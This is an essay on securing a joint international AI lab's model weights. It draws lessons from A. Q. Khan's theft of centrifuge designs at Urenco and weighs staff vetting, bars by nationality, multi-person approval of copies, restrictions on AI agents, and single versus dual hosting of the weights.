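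Khan started work in May 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Histories of the case usually describe his vetting as brief and his clearance as limited to less sensitive work. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that within a week Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance. His employers let him go back many times. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

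Khan also took secrets home. FDO needed some manufacturing reports in English, and he offered to have his wife translate them, although some were classified "confidential". The Dutch government's secret 1979 inquiry concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, including work on the 4M, the most modern Dutch design, according to a statement by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005). FDO's head of personnel, who listed the translated reports for the inquiry, was also its security inspector, so the same person had to keep posts filled and object if the people in them were unsafe.

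#### The warnings

Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began to monitor Khan soon after he joined FDO because he asked about technical matters outside his own projects. Frits Veerman, the laboratory's technical photographer, also grew suspicious. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) accepts that in 1975 Veerman twice rang FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary about a foreign colleague. In 1976 he mentioned to his supervisor that this colleague saw information for which Veerman had needed vetting. He put it cautiously because Khan and the supervisor got on well.

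The government's 1979 inquiry dated Veerman's first warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan left. By mid-1977 Veerman had firmer evidence, a letter from Khan asking him to photograph secret material. He showed it to FDO's management. According to the security service's record of a later interview, Veerman said a director thought it better to burn the letter. FDO applied for permission to dismiss him that October, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded in 2020 that his employer had wronged him. In a letter in Tweede Kamer (2022), a Dutch parliamentary paper, a minister expressed regret that Veerman had received no recognition for exposing the affair.

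The authorities acted only partly on their doubts about Khan. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975 but kept him on its staff. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied drawings and the details of nearly 100 suppliers. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that Ruud Lubbers, who was minister for economic affairs when Khan left, said in 2005 that the CIA had preferred to let Khan go and follow him. Laufer records two such American requests but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. On either account, an ally outside Urenco put its own intelligence gathering ahead of the partners' interest in an arrest.

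Britain raised the Khan affair with its partners in 1979, and in June Urenco's supervising committee agreed to review security, according to Hansard (1979). Tam Dalyell, an MP, later asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, replied that a confidential Dutch report had examined how well Dutch officials understood the importance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

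The version of the report that the Dutch parliament received in 1980 left out the 4M. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, it said that investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but that Pakistan had probably saved considerable time. Nuclear Monitor (2004) reports that the Dutch inquiry also found security at Urenco and FDO lax. The government published the full text in December 2005, according to the page for the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005). In 1983, a court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

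#### What the design would have changed

Under the three-grade design, Khan would have needed approval from both his employer and a joint security office, and staff at the Almelo gate would have checked his name against their list. The Dutch would have had three days to report the breach instead of four years. Veerman's case also suggests adding a way for employees to warn the joint office directly, without going through a boss who is the suspect's friend or a company that fears for its contracts.

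None of this would have erased what Khan had learned. Centrifuge drawings resemble a lab's research methods more than its weights, because an engineer can understand them, remember parts of them and carry the rest in a briefcase. Limits on copying therefore protect weights much better than they would have protected Urenco. But Khan needed time to turn his drawings into working machines. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, more than two years after he left the Netherlands, and its customers and rivals could in principle have responded in that time. Theft of a model would leave much less time to respond.

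### Can a lab vet people and still hire them?

Strict vetting might shut out many of the people a lab needs. The American think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Degrees are only a rough guide to where people were born, but a lab that refused everyone who took a first degree in China would lose more than a third of this group. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study that places 55 per cent of top AI talent in the United States and Britain, so a lab without those two countries would have to attract many people from abroad.

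NATO's rule that each state clears its own nationals would fit this workforce badly. India may not be a member of the lab, for example, and British authorities would know more than Indian ones about the recent life of an Indian researcher who had worked in London for eight years. The lab could base clearance on residence instead of nationality. A person who had spent the past five years in member states would have as long a checkable history as NATO requires for a SECRET clearance. Investigators would still know little about the earlier years, so the lab might require ten years of residence before giving anyone access to the weights.

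Delay is a more immediate problem. A new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to US government figures. A new recruit might therefore wait for clearance through most of the period in which a model's weights are worth guarding, while a private company could hire the same person within days.

Most recruits would not have to wait, however, if the lab kept the strictest checks for the few people who work near the weights. Slovakia expected each investigator to handle 33 cases a year. At that rate, clearing all 3,000 staff in one year would take about 91 investigators, while checking 100 people near the weights twice a year would take about six. The other staff could start in the open part of the lab after an ordinary background check and move later if their work required it.

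The smaller group would probably have to share less with colleagues than researchers like to. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind notes that many people have access to a large model's weights because training it takes many teams. The company has a team that continuously monitors who has access and looks for ways to reduce it. A lab could let most researchers test ideas on smaller models, but some would find that the full model behaves differently and ask for an exception. If managers granted every request, the group would soon grow from 100 people to 500.

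#### The case against a bar by nationality

A ban on certain nationalities would take less work than careful vetting and would have kept out Khan, but not Henk Slebos, a Dutchman who had worked for his country's navy and became one of Khan's main suppliers. Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, recounts that Slebos's former boss saw him with a suitcase of centrifuge drawings and warned Urenco's Dutch partner. Its security staff reportedly suggested that the former boss travel to Pakistan with Slebos and grab the suitcase himself. Dutch intelligence had also considered investigating Slebos more fully but decided against it.

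A ban would also treat thousands of honest people as suspects because of where they were born. EU law forbids most employers from discriminating between citizens of different member states, and a lab with members outside the EU would need its own rule. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that the EU's supercomputing partnership chose to impose nationality requirements in hiring, and argue that an AI lab should not do the same.

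The American studies of spies give some support to questions about foreign ties. This is enough to justify asking applicants about relatives abroad and checking again if circumstances change, but not to justify refusing everyone with a relative in China. The lab should also give refused applicants a summary of its reasons, which Václav Regner never received. Otherwise investigators could secretly apply a nationality ban that the written rules forbade.

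### What if almost nobody can copy the weights?

Vetting matters less if no employee can steal a model alone. A lab can require several people to approve each copy, limit how fast data leaves the building and build machines that run the weights without displaying them. As an invented example, suppose 20 people are allowed to help make copies, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the model. The chance that at least one of them is willing is about 18 per cent, while the chance that at least two are is about 1.7 per cent.

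| People needed to make a copy | Chance that at least this many of the 20 are willing |
|---|---|
| One | 18 per cent |
| Two | 1.7 per cent |
| Three | 0.1 per cent |

Even if vetting halved each person's chance of disloyalty, which would be an impressive result, the first figure would fall only to about 10 per cent. Requiring a second person lowers the risk much more. The thieves would also have to find each other, and approaching the wrong colleague could expose the plot.

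The calculation fails if the 20 people are not independent. A foreign service that recruits one of them may use that person to find another, and a government can order all its own nationals at the lab to help. The lab should require people from different states to approve each copy, so that a disloyal government would also have to recruit a foreigner. No authority can clear an AI agent with access to the lab's systems the way it clears a person, because the agent has no personal history to investigate and the threat of prison does not deter it. The lab would have to restrict what the agent can reach.

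These measures do little to protect research methods, which employees must understand to do their jobs. They also depend on the engineers who build and repair them. The lab would still need to vet those engineers thoroughly, but it would be vetting a few dozen people instead of thousands.

### Would everything end up in one country?

Security and cost both favour keeping the weights in one place. A single site needs only one set of guards, inspectors and specialised machines, and the first draft of rules for RAND's level 5 would keep each isolated system inside one building. The Centre for Future Generations argues that spreading chips across all the member countries would make training too inefficient. Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and partly because it thinks the Americans would refuse to join otherwise.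 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies led by the United States.

The other members would then depend on the host's good faith. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any decision made by simple majority. The three-grade design counts each state equally instead, so eight small contributors could suspend the country that paid for half the project. The United States would probably refuse those terms, and the others might have to accept weaker ones to get any agreement.

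A second host would reduce dependence on one host but create other risks. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen, and each host government has a 5 per cent chance of seizing its site and shutting the others out. These figures are again invented, and the chances are assumed to be independent.

| | One host | Two hosts |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the weights | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
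| At least one host seizes its copy | 5 per cent | 9.8 per cent |
| The other members lose every copy | 5 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

Members that mainly fear losing access would choose two hosts, while those that mainly fear one government having sole control of a powerful model might choose one host, or two so that no government had the only copy. Splitting the encryption key among all the members would help in both cases if it made a seized machine useless, but engineers have not yet shown that they can protect a running frontier model from the government on whose territory it runs.

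A country that could use the model only through a service might refuse to rely on it, as Britain did with Galileo. A joint lab could make this less likely by giving every member the right to inspect the host site, including states too small or too distrusted to hold the weights themselves. Inspectors from distrusted states would need an escort, and the lab would have to decide how much of its security to show people who might be looking for ways to breach it.
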